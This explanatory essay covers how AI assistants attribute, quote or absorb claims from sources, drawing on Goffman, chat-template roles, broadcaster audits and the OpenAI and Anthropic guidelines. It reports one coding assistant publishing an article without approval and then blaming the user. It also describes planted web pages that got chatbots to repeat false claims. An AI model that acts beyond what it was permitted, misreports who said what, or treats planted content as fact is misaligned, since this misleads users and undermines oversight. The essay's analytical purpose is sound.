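# How an AI assistant can keep its own statements distinct from what it quotes or relays

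## What it means for an assistant to speak for itself or relay others

An AI assistant is a program that uses a language model to answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Its answers usually mix its own claims with claims it passes on from web pages, files, search results and people. A manufacturer's warning and a chatbot's advice deserve different amounts of trust, and a reader who can't tell them apart doesn't know which to check.

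Suppose a woman asks a pharmacy's chatbot about the leaflet for her new hay fever tablets. She starts them on Friday and wants to know whether she can drive on Saturday. The chatbot replies: "The manufacturer warns, 'Do not drive until you know how the tablets affect you.' According to the leaflet, drowsiness is most common in the first three days. Saturday falls within those days, so I would take the train."

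The warning is quoted word for word from the manufacturer. The claim about the first three days is also the manufacturer's, but the chatbot reworded it from the leaflet's "Sleepiness occurs mainly on days 1 to 3 of treatment". The chatbot inferred the statement about Saturday from the leaflet and the user's remark about Friday, so it may be wrong if either of them is. The advice about the train is entirely the chatbot's own.

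The inference and the advice are *own statements*, claims that an assistant presents as true, or as its own judgement, without attributing them to a named speaker. A *relayed statement* is a claim that the assistant passes on from a document, a tool result or a person. It may be a *direct quotation*, which reproduces the source's exact words and marks them as such, or a *paraphrase*, which restates the claim in the assistant's words. "The manufacturer warns" and "according to the leaflet" are *attributions*, wording that identifies whose claim something is. An *endorsement* signals that the assistant also accepts the claim it relays, as in "the manufacturer rightly warns". A *citation* is a link or reference to a place where the reader can check a claim.

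When an assistant attributes a claim to a source, it also makes a claim of its own. If it writes "according to the leaflet, drowsiness is most common in the first three days," it asserts at least that the leaflet contains this claim. If it misreports the leaflet, it has made a false statement of its own, even if it names the source carefully.

### Why a citation is not an attribution

Suppose the chatbot drops "according to the leaflet" and writes only "Drowsiness is most common in the first three days", with a small link to the leaflet at the end. The reader can still check the claim, but the sentence now reads as the chatbot's own assertion, with the leaflet cited as evidence.

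UEFAP's *Reading*, a text for students of academic English, uses the linguist John Sinclair's distinction between averral and attribution. By convention, readers of non-fiction assume that the writer avers, or asserts, every statement that the writer does not attribute to another source. If a writer relays a claim without naming its source, readers will therefore take the claim as the writer's own.

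Academic writers face the same choice whenever they cite. Thomson (2021), in *making your writing authoritative a citation revision strategy*, compares two versions of one sentence. One recommends beginning a paper with a "tiny text" and cites Kamler and Thomson in brackets at the end. The other makes Kamler and Thomson the grammatical subject and says that they advocate the method. In Thomson's reading, the writer of the bracketed version signals agreement with the cited authors and makes their message part of the writer's own argument. A sentence cited with a link has the same structure as the bracketed version.

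Links also rarely show how much of a sentence they cover. If the chatbot writes "Drowsiness is most common in the first three days, so take the train on Saturday" and puts one link at the end, a reader could reasonably think the manufacturer recommends taking the train.

Machine-learning researchers often use "attribution" in a different sense from linguists. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) take it to mean the accurate use of source documents to support generated text. Under their definition, a system must supply a passage P along with its sentence s, and a typical hearer must be willing to affirm, at a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s". They interpret s relative to a time and fill in whatever the conversation leaves implicit. In their example, a system tells a user that George Harrison was 25 when his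 first solo album came out. The sentence passes because a Wikipedia paragraph gives his birth date as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968.

The system's sentence, "he was 25 years old", passes although it names no source. In the linguists' sense, it is the system's own statement, with good support. Conversely, "According to the leaflet, you may drink alcohol with these tablets" has a clear attribution but fails the test if the leaflet contains no such statement. A high support score therefore doesn't show whether readers can tell whose claim they are reading. It also doesn't show whether the claim is true, because Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to other measures.

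### Animator, author and principal

The word "speaker" covers several roles that one person usually fills. The sociologist Erving Goffman distinguished three of them in his essay "Footing" (1979, reprinted in *Forms of Talk*, 1981). The *animator* produces the words, as a mouth or a loudspeaker does. The *author* chooses the sentiments and the words that express them. The *principal* is the party whose position the words establish and who is committed to what they mean. Goodwin (2004), in *Participation*, gives the example of a press secretary who reads out a speechwriter's text on behalf of a head of state. Goffman's own examples include reading a deposition aloud and interpreting a speech that someone else may have written for the politician giving it.

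An assistant is the animator of everything in its replies. The other roles move around with the task.

| Task | Who chose the words | Whose position they express | What the assistant itself asserts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a landlord's email | The landlord, then the assistant in the new language | The landlord's | That the translation is faithful |
| Summarising a report | The assistant | The report's authors' | That the report makes these claims and that the selection is fair |
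| Advising a tenant | The assistant | The assistant's | The advice |
| Drafting the tenant's letter | The assistant, with the tenant | The tenant's, once she adopts the letter | Only its remarks about the draft |

The pronoun "I" does not show whether the assistant is speaking for itself. It refers to the landlord in the translated email, to the tenant in the letter, and to the assistant only in the advice. Goffman makes the same observation about quoted speech, in which "I" refers to a character in the report and not the person now talking.

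Context can make an attribution clear without any explicit wording. Goffman notes that if someone asks what a colleague said, a bare "Shut the window" counts as the colleague's words because the question has already identified the speaker. Similarly, a user who asks an assistant for the instruction on the boiler notice will understand "Close the valve" as the notice's wording. If she then pastes only that answer into a message to her neighbour, the attribution is lost because it depended on the question.

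Summaries are harder to classify than the table suggests. *Determining Accountability in AI-Assisted Scholarship* (O'Driscoll and McGreal, 2026) extends Goffman's scheme so that several parties can share a role. It discusses a Reith Lecture by the historian Rutger Bregman from which the BBC, on legal advice, cut a phrase before broadcast. Bregman was the sole principal in the hall, but O'Driscoll and McGreal think the cut made the BBC a second principal, accountable for the broadcast version. If they are right, an assistant that drops "mainly" from the leaflet's sentence about sleepiness shares responsibility for the resulting stronger claim, which the leaflet never made.

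O'Driscoll and McGreal argue more firmly that the human who decides what to keep in a draft and stands behind the result remains the principal, even when an AI system does much of the work of choosing words. They are writing about scholarly publishing, but their reasoning also applies to a letter that a tenant reads and signs. It applies less well if she signs the letter without reading it, because she may then make a claim that nobody believed, such as a date for the first leak that the assistant invented.

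Philosophers disagree about whether an assistant can be a principal in the full sense. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, set out both sides. Chatbots seem to have the function of informing people, and they will defend, explain or retract a claim when a user challenges it. People object when a chatbot makes up a fact but not when it makes up a short story they asked for, which suggests that it presents only some of its output as fact. On the other side, assertion may require understanding, the capacity for beliefs and intentions, or a grasp of what the hearer thinks, which chatbots may lack. Butlin and Viebahn object that, to assert something, a speaker must have something to lose when its credibility falls. They imagine a thermometer that responds to criticism by recalibrating itself after enough complaints, and nobody would say that it asserts the temperature.

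One compromise treats the chatbot as a proxy, like a girl sent to the shop to pass on her father's request for flour. Williams and Bayne reply that the girl is obviously speaking for someone, whereas in an ordinary exchange it is hard to find anyone the chatbot is speaking for. They prefer to call what chatbots do "proto-assertion", an edge case of assertion. Developers can leave this question open, because whether a sentence counts as the assistant's own statement depends on how the assistant presents it. A reader can recognise "I would take the train" as the chatbot's advice without a theory of machine belief.

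### What a chat model receives

A chat model receives a conversation as a single sequence of text, so it can't tell speakers apart by voice and face the way people can. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for developers, stresses that a chat model is still a program that continues a sequence of tokens (words and word fragments). Software joins the messages into one text using a *chat template*, a fixed format that differs from model to model. Each message gets a *role label*, which shows whether it came from the system (usually the operator's instructions), the user, the assistant or, in many formats, a tool.

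Two models fine-tuned from the same base, Mistral-7B, use different sets of these markers, and Hugging Face warns that performance drops drastically with the wrong set. If the prompt doesn't end with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

The *harness* is the program around the model. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as passing user input and tool results to the model and returning what the model generates. Modular's *Agent harnesses* adds that the harness maintains the state of the conversation, carries out the actions it has approved and decides whether to prompt the model again. The harness also handles *retrieval*, which means fetching pages or passages that bear on the question and inserting their text into the sequence.

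For the leaflet question, that sequence might begin with a marker for the system message, followed by the pharmacy's instruction, "Help customers understand their medicines." Another marker opens the user's turn, which contains her question about Saturday. The assistant turn that follows doesn't answer her yet and contains only a request to a search tool for the leaflet. A marker with the tool's name then introduces the leaflet, including its warning about driving and its sentence about days 1 to 3. The sequence ends with a marker that opens another assistant turn, and the model writes its answer from there.

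OpenAI (2025) documents a real format of this sort, called harmony, for its gpt-oss models. It has five roles because it separates the developer's instructions from the system message, and it labels each tool result with the tool's name. Under the standard instructions for its web browser tool, the model must cite pages by number and line and quote no more than ten words directly. A model that follows these instructions will paraphrase most of what it reads and add a citation, and attribution is easiest to lose when those two are combined.

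Anthropic's programming interface for its Claude models stores nothing between requests by default, so when the user asks a follow-up question, the harness sends the full conversation again, with the model's earlier replies under the assistant label. Developers may also write replies under that label themselves, which Anthropic calls "synthetic assistant messages". Hugging Face describes a related technique, prefilling, in which the developer writes the first words of a reply and the model continues from them.

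A role label therefore records where the harness put a piece of text, but doesn't prove who wrote it. Labels also apply only to whole messages. When a user pastes in her landlord's email, his demands get the user label. Likewise, the manufacturer's warning in the chatbot's answer about the tablets gets the assistant label. Some models also make little use of the labels they get. Li and colleagues found that 13 of 25 open models internally distinguished their own messages from other people's.

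### Three ways to get it wrong

*Unattributed relay* is the error of stating a source's claim as if it were the assistant's own. For example, an assistant might say "You can safely drive after three days" without mentioning that the claim comes from one company's leaflet. Many statements, such as the boiling point of water, are harmless without a source because the assistant is not relaying anyone in particular. Leaving out the source becomes a problem when a claim rests on one party's word and the reader cannot tell.

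*False attribution* means crediting a source or person with words or views that came from the assistant or someone else. An assistant does this if it writes "The manufacturer recommends taking the train" when the manufacturer made no such recommendation. It can also falsely attribute words to the user, as when it writes "as you said, you feel fine on these tablets" to someone who never said so.

*Confusion between speakers* happens earlier, when the model or the harness misattributes part of the conversation. In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, the programmer Gareth Dwyer (2026) describes asking Anthropic's coding assistant to find the five worst typos in a draft article. It found them, then wrote itself a message saying roughly that the typos were intentional and that it should publish, and published the article. When Dwyer asked about this, it replied, "Ha, no that was your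 message!"

Dwyer at first suspected that the harness was somehow labelling the model's internal messages as the user's, which would explain why the model was so confident (*Claude mixes up who said what*, 2026). Readers then reported similar lapses with other interfaces and other companies' models, often in conversations close to the limit of how much text a model can take in, so a fault in one harness is a less complete explanation. These reports are anecdotes with screenshots and don't show how often the error occurs. They do show why the error needs its own name, because it takes a different check to find. Someone can catch an unattributed relay or a false attribution to a document by comparing an answer with its sources, but Dwyer needed the record of the conversation to find out who told the assistant to publish.

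## How quoted text ends up as the assistant's own advice

Journalists have done much of the checking of assistants' answers against their sources, partly because the names assistants misuse are often those of news organisations. The fullest record of their checks is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a joint study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters.

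### What the broadcasters counted

Twenty-two public broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, each put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The questions came from real audience searches ("Who is the Pope?", "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?"), and the organisers did not choose them to provoke errors. Before each question, the broadcaster added a request to use that broadcaster's material where possible.

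Then 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers to the shared questions without knowing which assistant had produced each one. Some broadcasters also asked their own questions, and a few of the examples below come from those. The journalists called a problem significant if it could materially mislead a reader, and 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. The most common were sourcing problems, found in 31% of answers, including missing links and links that didn't support the claims beside them. Four narrower measures are relevant to whether readers can tell who is making a claim.

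| Problem | Answers it could affect | Share with a significant problem | Spread between assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A direct quotation doesn't match the source or names the wrong speaker | 1,053 with quotations | 12% | 4% for Copilot, 20% for Gemini |
| The answer blurs opinion and fact, or credits an opinion to the wrong party | 2,709 | 6% | 6% to 8% |
| The answer adds a value judgement to the broadcaster's material ("editorialization") | 2,221 that referred to that material | 6% | 3% for Copilot, 11% for Gemini |
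| "According to" a broadcaster, with no link to back it up | 2,709 | 15% | 54% for Gemini, at most 4% for the others |

This kind of editorialization is a false attribution. ChatGPT wrote that Trump had often used "simplistic, even flawed, methods" to set tariffs and cited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which had used neither word. The journalists found this about as often as they found opinion blurred with fact, so a developer who checks only for missing attributions will miss many of the problems.

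EBU suspects that Gemini's 54% reflects prompts that asked for a particular broadcaster's material, and that Gemini responded by naming the broadcaster without using its work. When asked to use CBC News on the Los Angeles fires, it offered a breakdown "according to CBC News" with five links, none of which led to CBC. Someone who asks about the fires without naming a broadcaster would probably see fewer such phrases. But people do ask assistants what a particular organisation says about something, and they are the most likely to get an attribution that exists only because they asked for it.

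The 6% is a rough figure, partly because the raters had a stake in the outcome. They worked for the organisations whose material the assistants were using, and CBC/Radio-Canada was one of several Canadian media companies suing OpenAI. Hiding the assistants' names prevents favouritism between products, but not a general readiness to find fault. The project teams rechecked every problem that a rater had marked as significant, which should have removed many false alarms but couldn't recover anything a rater had overlooked. The share of significant problems on opinion and fact also ranged from 1% at one broadcaster to 17% at another, and EBU accepts that people probably applied the scale differently.

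The BBC had already run a similar test on its own in December 2024. Between that round and the second, the share of answers with significant problems in separating opinion from fact fell from 12% of 362 answers to 3% of 237. The first round mostly used paid versions of the assistants and the second used free ones, which if anything should have made the second round look worse. The makers have since replaced the models tested, so these percentages can't be taken as the error rates of current assistants. ChatGPT, for example, ran on GPT-4o during the study, had moved to GPT-5 by October 2025 and has changed models again since.

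### Three claims traced from source to answer

The individual cases have aged better than the percentages, because they show how a claim changes owner.

Czech Radio asked Copilot what NATO does, and part of the answer was that membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history". That praise came from the politician Alexandr Vondra, in an interview Copilot used as its source. Czech Radio's evaluator objected that Copilot had turned the interviewee's quotes into facts. This may be especially likely with interviews, because a printed interview often names the speaker once at the top and then gives his answers without any "he said". A program that retrieves a passage from the middle can pick up the opinion without the name.

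Radio-Canada asked Copilot how Trump had calculated his tariffs. Copilot answered that the United States was imposing tariffs equivalent to those of its trading partners, and that the calculation took account of industry subsidies, taxes and restrictive regulations. This was the White House's explanation, and Radio-Canada's evaluator pointed out that several economists had refuted it. The White House is a good source for its own explanation, but Copilot used it as a source for how the tariffs worked. Readers get less warning here than in the NATO case, because "the best security guarantees in modern history" at least sounds like something a politician would say, whereas the tariff answer reads like a neutral description of a procedure.

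The Orbán case shows the opposite error, false attribution. Swedish Television (SVT) asked Gemini whether Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, was a dictator. Gemini first said, correctly, that SVT News and other sources report widespread criticism of his rule. Further down, it wrote that "critics, including SVT and other news sources, argue". By the end, it said that many commentators, "including SVT", were pointing out that Orbán was gradually dismantling liberal democracy, and it linked that sentence to the Center for American Progress, an American think tank. In Goffman's terms, Gemini had made SVT the principal behind criticism that SVT had only reported. SVT called this "deeply troubling", since it had not criticised Orbán.

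Gemini and Copilot did the same to other broadcasters. Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with an analysis of climate change and fire risk by Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. Gemini credited the Belgian broadcaster VRT with financial economist Tom Simonts's statement that the AI revolution would not have happened without Nvidia. In each case the assistant named the publisher instead of the person, which is an easy mistake to make when the link goes to the publisher's site. Such mistakes may harm the publisher, since 42% of adults in BBC research cited by EBU said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors.

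### What tests in 2026 found

For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods and rates news sites for reliability. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran had spread and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. One question of the second kind was "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", when in fact Russia had shelled it. In mid-July they put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and to four search engines.

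The chatbots rebutted the false story in about three-quarters of cases. An answer counted as a rebuttal only if it challenged the story at the start, analysed the claim or its sourcing accurately and reached the right conclusion. The AI summaries that Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo place above their search results did worse. Together they rebutted most of the stories, but Bing's summaries failed to do so more than half the time. A first page of ordinary search links let a falsehood pass unchallenged more often than the chatbots did, but less often than the summaries.

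ChatGPT handled reported figures well when asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president. It wrote that the numbers appeared to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from publicly audited data, which told the reader where the numbers came from and why the source mattered.

Meta AI, by contrast, named a source clearly but was wrong about it when NPR and NewsGuard asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who had received medical treatment in France had stayed there illegally. "The claim comes from a report by French magazine Le Point in 2025," the assistant replied, and it described what the magazine had supposedly reported. Le Point had published no such story. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had circulated a video that impersonated the magazine. The attribution made the falsehood more believable. Meta AI also said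 it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph and again at the end.

Google objected to the method, arguing that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links. DuckDuckGo made a similar complaint. Rarity matters if the question is how often ordinary users meet propaganda, which the test doesn't measure. The objection about context is weaker, at least for answers like Meta AI's, where the doubt came long after the claim. All the questions were in English, and NPR relied on NewsGuard's fact-checks and judged the gist of each answer, not every sentence. NPR also scored whether an assistant challenged a falsehood, not whether it made clear who was speaking, so Meta AI's answer failed even though it attributed the claim.

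Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes the results of an audit on the American midterm elections that NewsGuard published through the news outlet POLITICO in September 2026. NewsGuard gave seven chatbots election prompts involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning partisan websites that look like local newspapers. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one such site, and only one answer identified a site it cited as partisan.

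The answers often included the names of these sites. A reader might well see "The Alaska Independent" in an answer, but would not learn that an organisation called American Independent Media publishes it, or that the Republican-aligned group One Nation is behind The Alaska Navigator. A name that doesn't reveal the owner does little to help a reader judge how far to trust a claim. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text itself.

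NewsGuard has a commercial interest in finding unlabelled partisan sources, because it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays its reliability ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. As Novaknown notes, POLITICO did not replicate the audit. That is no reason to think NewsGuard miscounted the links, but it chose the twelve sites and the prompts, so the audit can't show how often voters encounter such sites in general. The ranking of the chatbots is also less certain than it looks. ChatGPT did worst at 70.8% and Grok best at 29.2%, but the published percentages correspond to only 24 answers each, so one answer changes a score by about four percentage points.

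A month later NPR found a case in which ChatGPT turned campaign material into something very close to voting advice. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reports asking ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann at the top of its answer, with the words "Most detailed published affordability plan" and a link to the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon, the only source for that claim, was a thinly disguised advertisement. All 16 stories it had published were about McCann, so it couldn't support a comparison between candidates. But "most detailed" reads as ChatGPT's own verdict.

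NPR found links to the same network of sites in 19 of ChatGPT's answers, about half of those it collected, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026). NPR could not find out who runs the sites. The Washington Post ran a similar test on the Ballot Brief, a site one man built with AI to influence chatbots' election answers. ChatGPT cited it in 22% of its election answers and Copilot in 75%, according to the results quoted in Werdmuller's *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (2026). Claude at first used established voter guides from nonprofit groups, but frequently linked to the Ballot Brief in the Post's second round.

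### Planted pages, jokes and other people's posts

One short web page can be enough to get AI assistants to repeat a false claim. Early in 2026, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a page called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" and published it on his personal website. He ranked himself first, based on a South Dakota contest that never took place. Within a day, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) and ChatGPT were confidently repeating the claim, but Claude was not, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026).

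Germain had also invented a ranking of traffic police who hula-hoop. The host of Scientific American's podcast interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* searched for it during the recording. Google showed her a summary claiming that several officers had gained attention for bringing hula-hooping into their routines, and naming two of them, but none of these officers exist.

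The experiment is limited because almost nobody searches for hot-dog-eating journalists, as Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out. One page therefore had little competition. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to displace Germain with her own page and failed. Germain thinks his BBC article helped keep him on top because it repeated the claim, even though it explained that the claim was false. If he is right, debunking a claim can strengthen it in a system that counts mentions without tracking who asserted what.

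Germain says this is worse than ordinary search spam because an AI answer presents the claim in the assistant's own voice. Someone who finds his page through a search engine can see that the man who calls himself the champion also owns the website, and will discount the claim. An AI answer removes that clue, and although it may include a link, Germain says that people click on links much less than they used to.

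He found the same pattern in more serious subjects. Answers about personal finance included sponsored and self-promotional content, and a review of a medical product was based on a fake study that a company had put online. He didn't name the product in the interview, so that case is hard to check.

Two better-known safety cases date from 2024, soon after Google launched AI Overviews. One answer recommended mixing glue into the cheese to stop it sliding off a pizza, an idea taken from a joke in a Reddit comment. Another advised eating at least one small rock a day, which came from the satirical newspaper The Onion. The glue comment was plainly a joke when read among other Reddit comments, but in a box at the top of Google's search results it looked like Google's own cooking tip. The rock answer credited geologists at Berkeley, which only made it sound more authoritative.

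Assistants can also pick up views from the people they are talking to. In July 2025 Grok, the assistant that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, posted a series of antisemitic replies. xAI apologised and said that an update, live for about 16 hours, had made the bot susceptible to existing posts by X users, including extremist ones. It blamed several lines in the bot's instructions, including one to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. Grok then repeated the views it found in a thread under its own name. xAI was explaining its own failure and had an interest in placing the fault outside the underlying model. If its account is accurate, readers could have found where the opinions came from only by looking at the conversation itself, as in Dwyer's case.

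### How a claim loses its speaker

The broadcasters counted errors but not their causes, so their figures can't show which cause is most common. Their examples do show several distinct causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

In the simplest case, the assistant drops the attribution. Sources use many words to say who said what, and an assistant that condenses a page into a sentence can save space by cutting them. For example, ZDF correctly credited a statement about Türkiye's EU membership to the European Parliament. Perplexity reproduced the statement without naming the Parliament, and changed the wording while keeping the quotation marks.

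A claim's attribution can also become vague before the assistant retrieves it. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini credited one claim to a Wikipedia page. That page credited it to "some media outlets" and referred to a paywalled article in Le Monde. Even an assistant that reported the page accurately could not have told the user whose claim it was without tracing it past that page.

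Assistants sometimes keep the attribution but lose the hedge. After the 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, the United States Geological Survey's forecasting model gave a 35% probability of between 10,000 and 100,000 deaths. Gemini wrote that the Survey had "initially estimated that the death toll could exceed 10,000". This names the Survey as the source but omits the probability, so the reader can't tell that the model rated this range less likely than not. Perplexity said that the figures from the same forecast "have not been officially confirmed", a hedge that suits a provisional body count rather than a forecast made just after the quake.

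Leaving out a qualification can also make a claim weaker, so a developer who looks only for exaggeration will miss some errors. ChatGPT told VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, or about 11%. In the source, researchers had recorded 219 disasters but had enough information to investigate only 29, and climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86%.

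When an assistant quotes satire or marketing, it can copy the words and the name correctly and still misrepresent what the speaker was doing. In the Musk answer, Gemini presented the contents of a comic radio segment as information from Radio France. Perplexity used a satirical column as evidence that arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla can now bring shame on the owner. The answer was otherwise factual, and nothing in it marked that sentence as a joke.

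Promotional language is harder to spot than comedy because it isn't meant to be absurd. Copilot, working only from FIFA's material, called the 2026 World Cup a "historic event for global football". Gemini described Nvidia's graphics cards as the "leading choice for gamers" in an answer where half the sources were Nvidia's own pages. A buyer who reads that gets advertising copy presented as the assistant's advice. Adding "according to Nvidia" would fix most of that problem. The comedy needed to be labelled as comedy, and attributing it to Radio France instead made things worse.

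A confident tone can also hide whose view an answer is giving. ChatGPT told the Spanish broadcaster RTVE that Marine Le Pen's situation "represents a turning point in French politics", without saying whose assessment this was. The Georgian broadcaster GPB complained of answers that read like polished news articles and imply a consensus that nobody has established. Across the shared and local questions, assistants declined to answer only 17 times out of 3,113. EBU quotes OpenAI researchers who argue that training and testing reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. This would explain confident answers in general, but it doesn't fully explain why assistants leave out a source's uncertainty or partisanship when they only had to report it.

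It isn't clear that newer models have stopped presenting quoted text as their own. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, an audit of four chatbots with 3,136 prompts, reports a 90% chance of a material flaw in an answer about the midterms. That figure combines factual errors, partisan lean and links to foreign state media, so it doesn't measure lost attribution. But The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) adds that in many cases the confidence of the answers made the bias or inaccuracy more misleading. A chatbot can state a White House talking point, an Nvidia slogan and the date of the World Cup final in the same even tone, which makes such flaws harder to notice because most readers have only the wording to go on.

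## Deciding which statements the assistant should stand behind

Copilot vouched for NATO's security guarantees because it dropped the name of the politician who had praised them. Probably nobody at Microsoft had decided that it should vouch for them. A developer who wants to prevent this needs a rule for choosing among four ways of handling a claim. The assistant can assert the claim, attribute it to whoever made it, attribute it and add an assessment, or relay it while explicitly declining to endorse it.

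### Four questions, in order

Suppose a tenant pastes in an email from her landlord. He writes that the lease makes her responsible for the boiler and that she owes him £400 for a repair.

The assistant should first ask who originated the claim, which here was the landlord. If it starts by asking whether a claim is true, it will tend to drop the names from the claims it believes. If a claim belongs to nobody in particular, as with the boiling point of water, the assistant can assert it without attribution. It should also present its own inferences as its own, since no source is responsible for them. When it can't trace a claim to whoever made it, as with the Wikipedia page that credited "some media outlets", it can name the page and add that the page doesn't identify who made the claim.

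Whether the assistant should stand behind a statement depends partly on whether the user asked for a report or for advice. If a tenant asks what her landlord wants, "£400 for the boiler" is a complete answer, because her question makes clear that the demand is his. If she asks "Do I have to pay?", a reply that only repeats his reading of the lease doesn't answer her, and she may well take it as a yes.

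*Does the assistant have grounds of its own?* Its reason to believe or doubt a claim must come from somewhere other than the person making it. If the tenant has also pasted in the lease, and clause 8 makes the landlord responsible for boiler repairs, the assistant has good grounds to doubt him. Ten pages that copied Germain's hot-dog ranking would support it no better than his own page did, because repetition adds no evidence. What a model learned in training also counts as grounds, but the model often can't identify the source or date of what it learned. That matters a good deal for the law on rented housing, which differs between countries and changes, but hardly at all for boiling points.

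If the claim is wrong, the tenant could pay money she doesn't owe, or refuse to pay money she does. An assistant needs better grounds for asserting something when the stakes are higher, and it should show more of the source. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives two examples of serious mistakes: a wrong medication dose, and inaccurate, damaging information about a person. The user can at least check the dose, but someone the assistant falsely accuses is usually not in the conversation and can't object.

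| Outcome | When it fits | What the assistant might write to the tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Assert | The claim is common knowledge, or it is the assistant's own inference or advice | "His email and clause 8 contradict each other." |
| Attribute | She wants a report, and the bare claim is unlikely to mislead her | "Your landlord is asking for £400 for the boiler repair." |
| Attribute and assess | She wants advice, and the assistant has grounds of its own | "He says the boiler is your responsibility, but clause 8 makes it his." |
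| Decline to endorse | She wants advice, and the assistant can't tell whether the claim is true | "He says the lease makes you responsible. I'd need to see the lease to know whether he's right." |

The assistant can decline to endorse a claim without refusing to answer. In the last reply, it still tells her what he claims and which document would settle it.

The third question is the weakest part of the procedure because it relies on a model to recognise when its grounds are poor. The assistants in the broadcasters' study almost never declined to answer, so models may not do this reliably. A long answer also contains too many claims for an assistant to label each one, so it makes sense to apply the procedure most strictly to the claims the user would act on.

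### What OpenAI's rules settle

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the company now groups its guidance under five values, one of which is honesty and transparency, meaning that the model should be truthful about what it knows, does and is uncertain about. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the previous version and found that the "chain of command", which ranks whose instructions take priority, "remains fundamentally unchanged". The October 2025 wording is therefore still a fair guide to how OpenAI wants its models to treat quoted text.

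In that version, instructions have five levels of authority, from root rules that nobody can override in a conversation to guidelines that context alone can override. Tool results, the assistant's own earlier messages, and quoted or untrusted text inside anyone else's message have no authority. The model should ignore instructions in such text unless someone with authority has told it to follow them. If the landlord ends his email with "Reply today to confirm that you will pay", the assistant should not confirm anything for the tenant unless she asks it to.

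According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the same version allows exceptions in which models may treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority, if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. For example, someone who asks a coding assistant to install a program presumably wants it to follow the program's installation guide.

These rules cover what a document tells the assistant to do, but not how to report what the document claims. Germain's hot-dog page worked by making a claim, so an assistant could follow the chain of command perfectly and still state that he was the champion.

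OpenAI asks the assistant to describe the significant views on a disputed question fairly and to explain how much support each one has. Its honesty rule also covers deliberate omissions that would materially change what the user understands. Repeating a manufacturer's claim about its own tablets without naming the manufacturer as the source could be such an omission.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) treats truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that only an explicit instruction can override. OpenAI argues that requiring users to ask for a different factual stance keeps the shift "transparent and legible". The shift is clear to a user who gives the instruction herself, but developers can give it too, and OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know that developer messages exist. A drug company could instruct its chatbot to present the company's claims as settled fact,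 and customers would see the answer but not the instruction. OpenAI has promised not to use system messages to compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. It encourages other developers to follow the same principles but doesn't require them to.

An assistant can also pick up a claim from the wording of a question. When NPR and NewsGuard asked "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", any chatbot that listed reasons would have endorsed a Russian falsehood without stating it. OpenAI clarified in August 2026 how its models should handle false or unsupported premises. Under the procedure above, the assistant has to decide whether it accepts the question's premise before it gives the explanation the user asked for.

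The October 2026 revision may make it harder to see when the assistant's statements rely on context such as a user's history. Mowshowitz describes several new pages on using such context, including advice to work it in silently or naturally when possible. This makes conversation smoother. But suppose the woman with the hay fever tablets mentioned in March that she never gets drowsy, and in June the assistant tells her she can drive, relying on that remark without saying so. If the remark is out of date, she can't correct it unless she knows the advice depends on it.

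Written rules don't guarantee the behaviour they describe, either. OpenAI measured overall compliance with the Spec at 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company has since released newer models. The percentages cover everything from safety to tone, so they don't measure attribution errors specifically.

### What Anthropic's constitution adds

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement than OpenAI does. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October revision widened the gap. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) applies strict standards of honesty to *sincere assertions*, which are statements the model puts forward as true in its own voice. Playing devil's advocate or a character in a story is different. Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical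 Framework*, gives both as examples of what Anthropic calls "performative assertions", which deceive no one as long as the listener knows the model is not speaking for itself.

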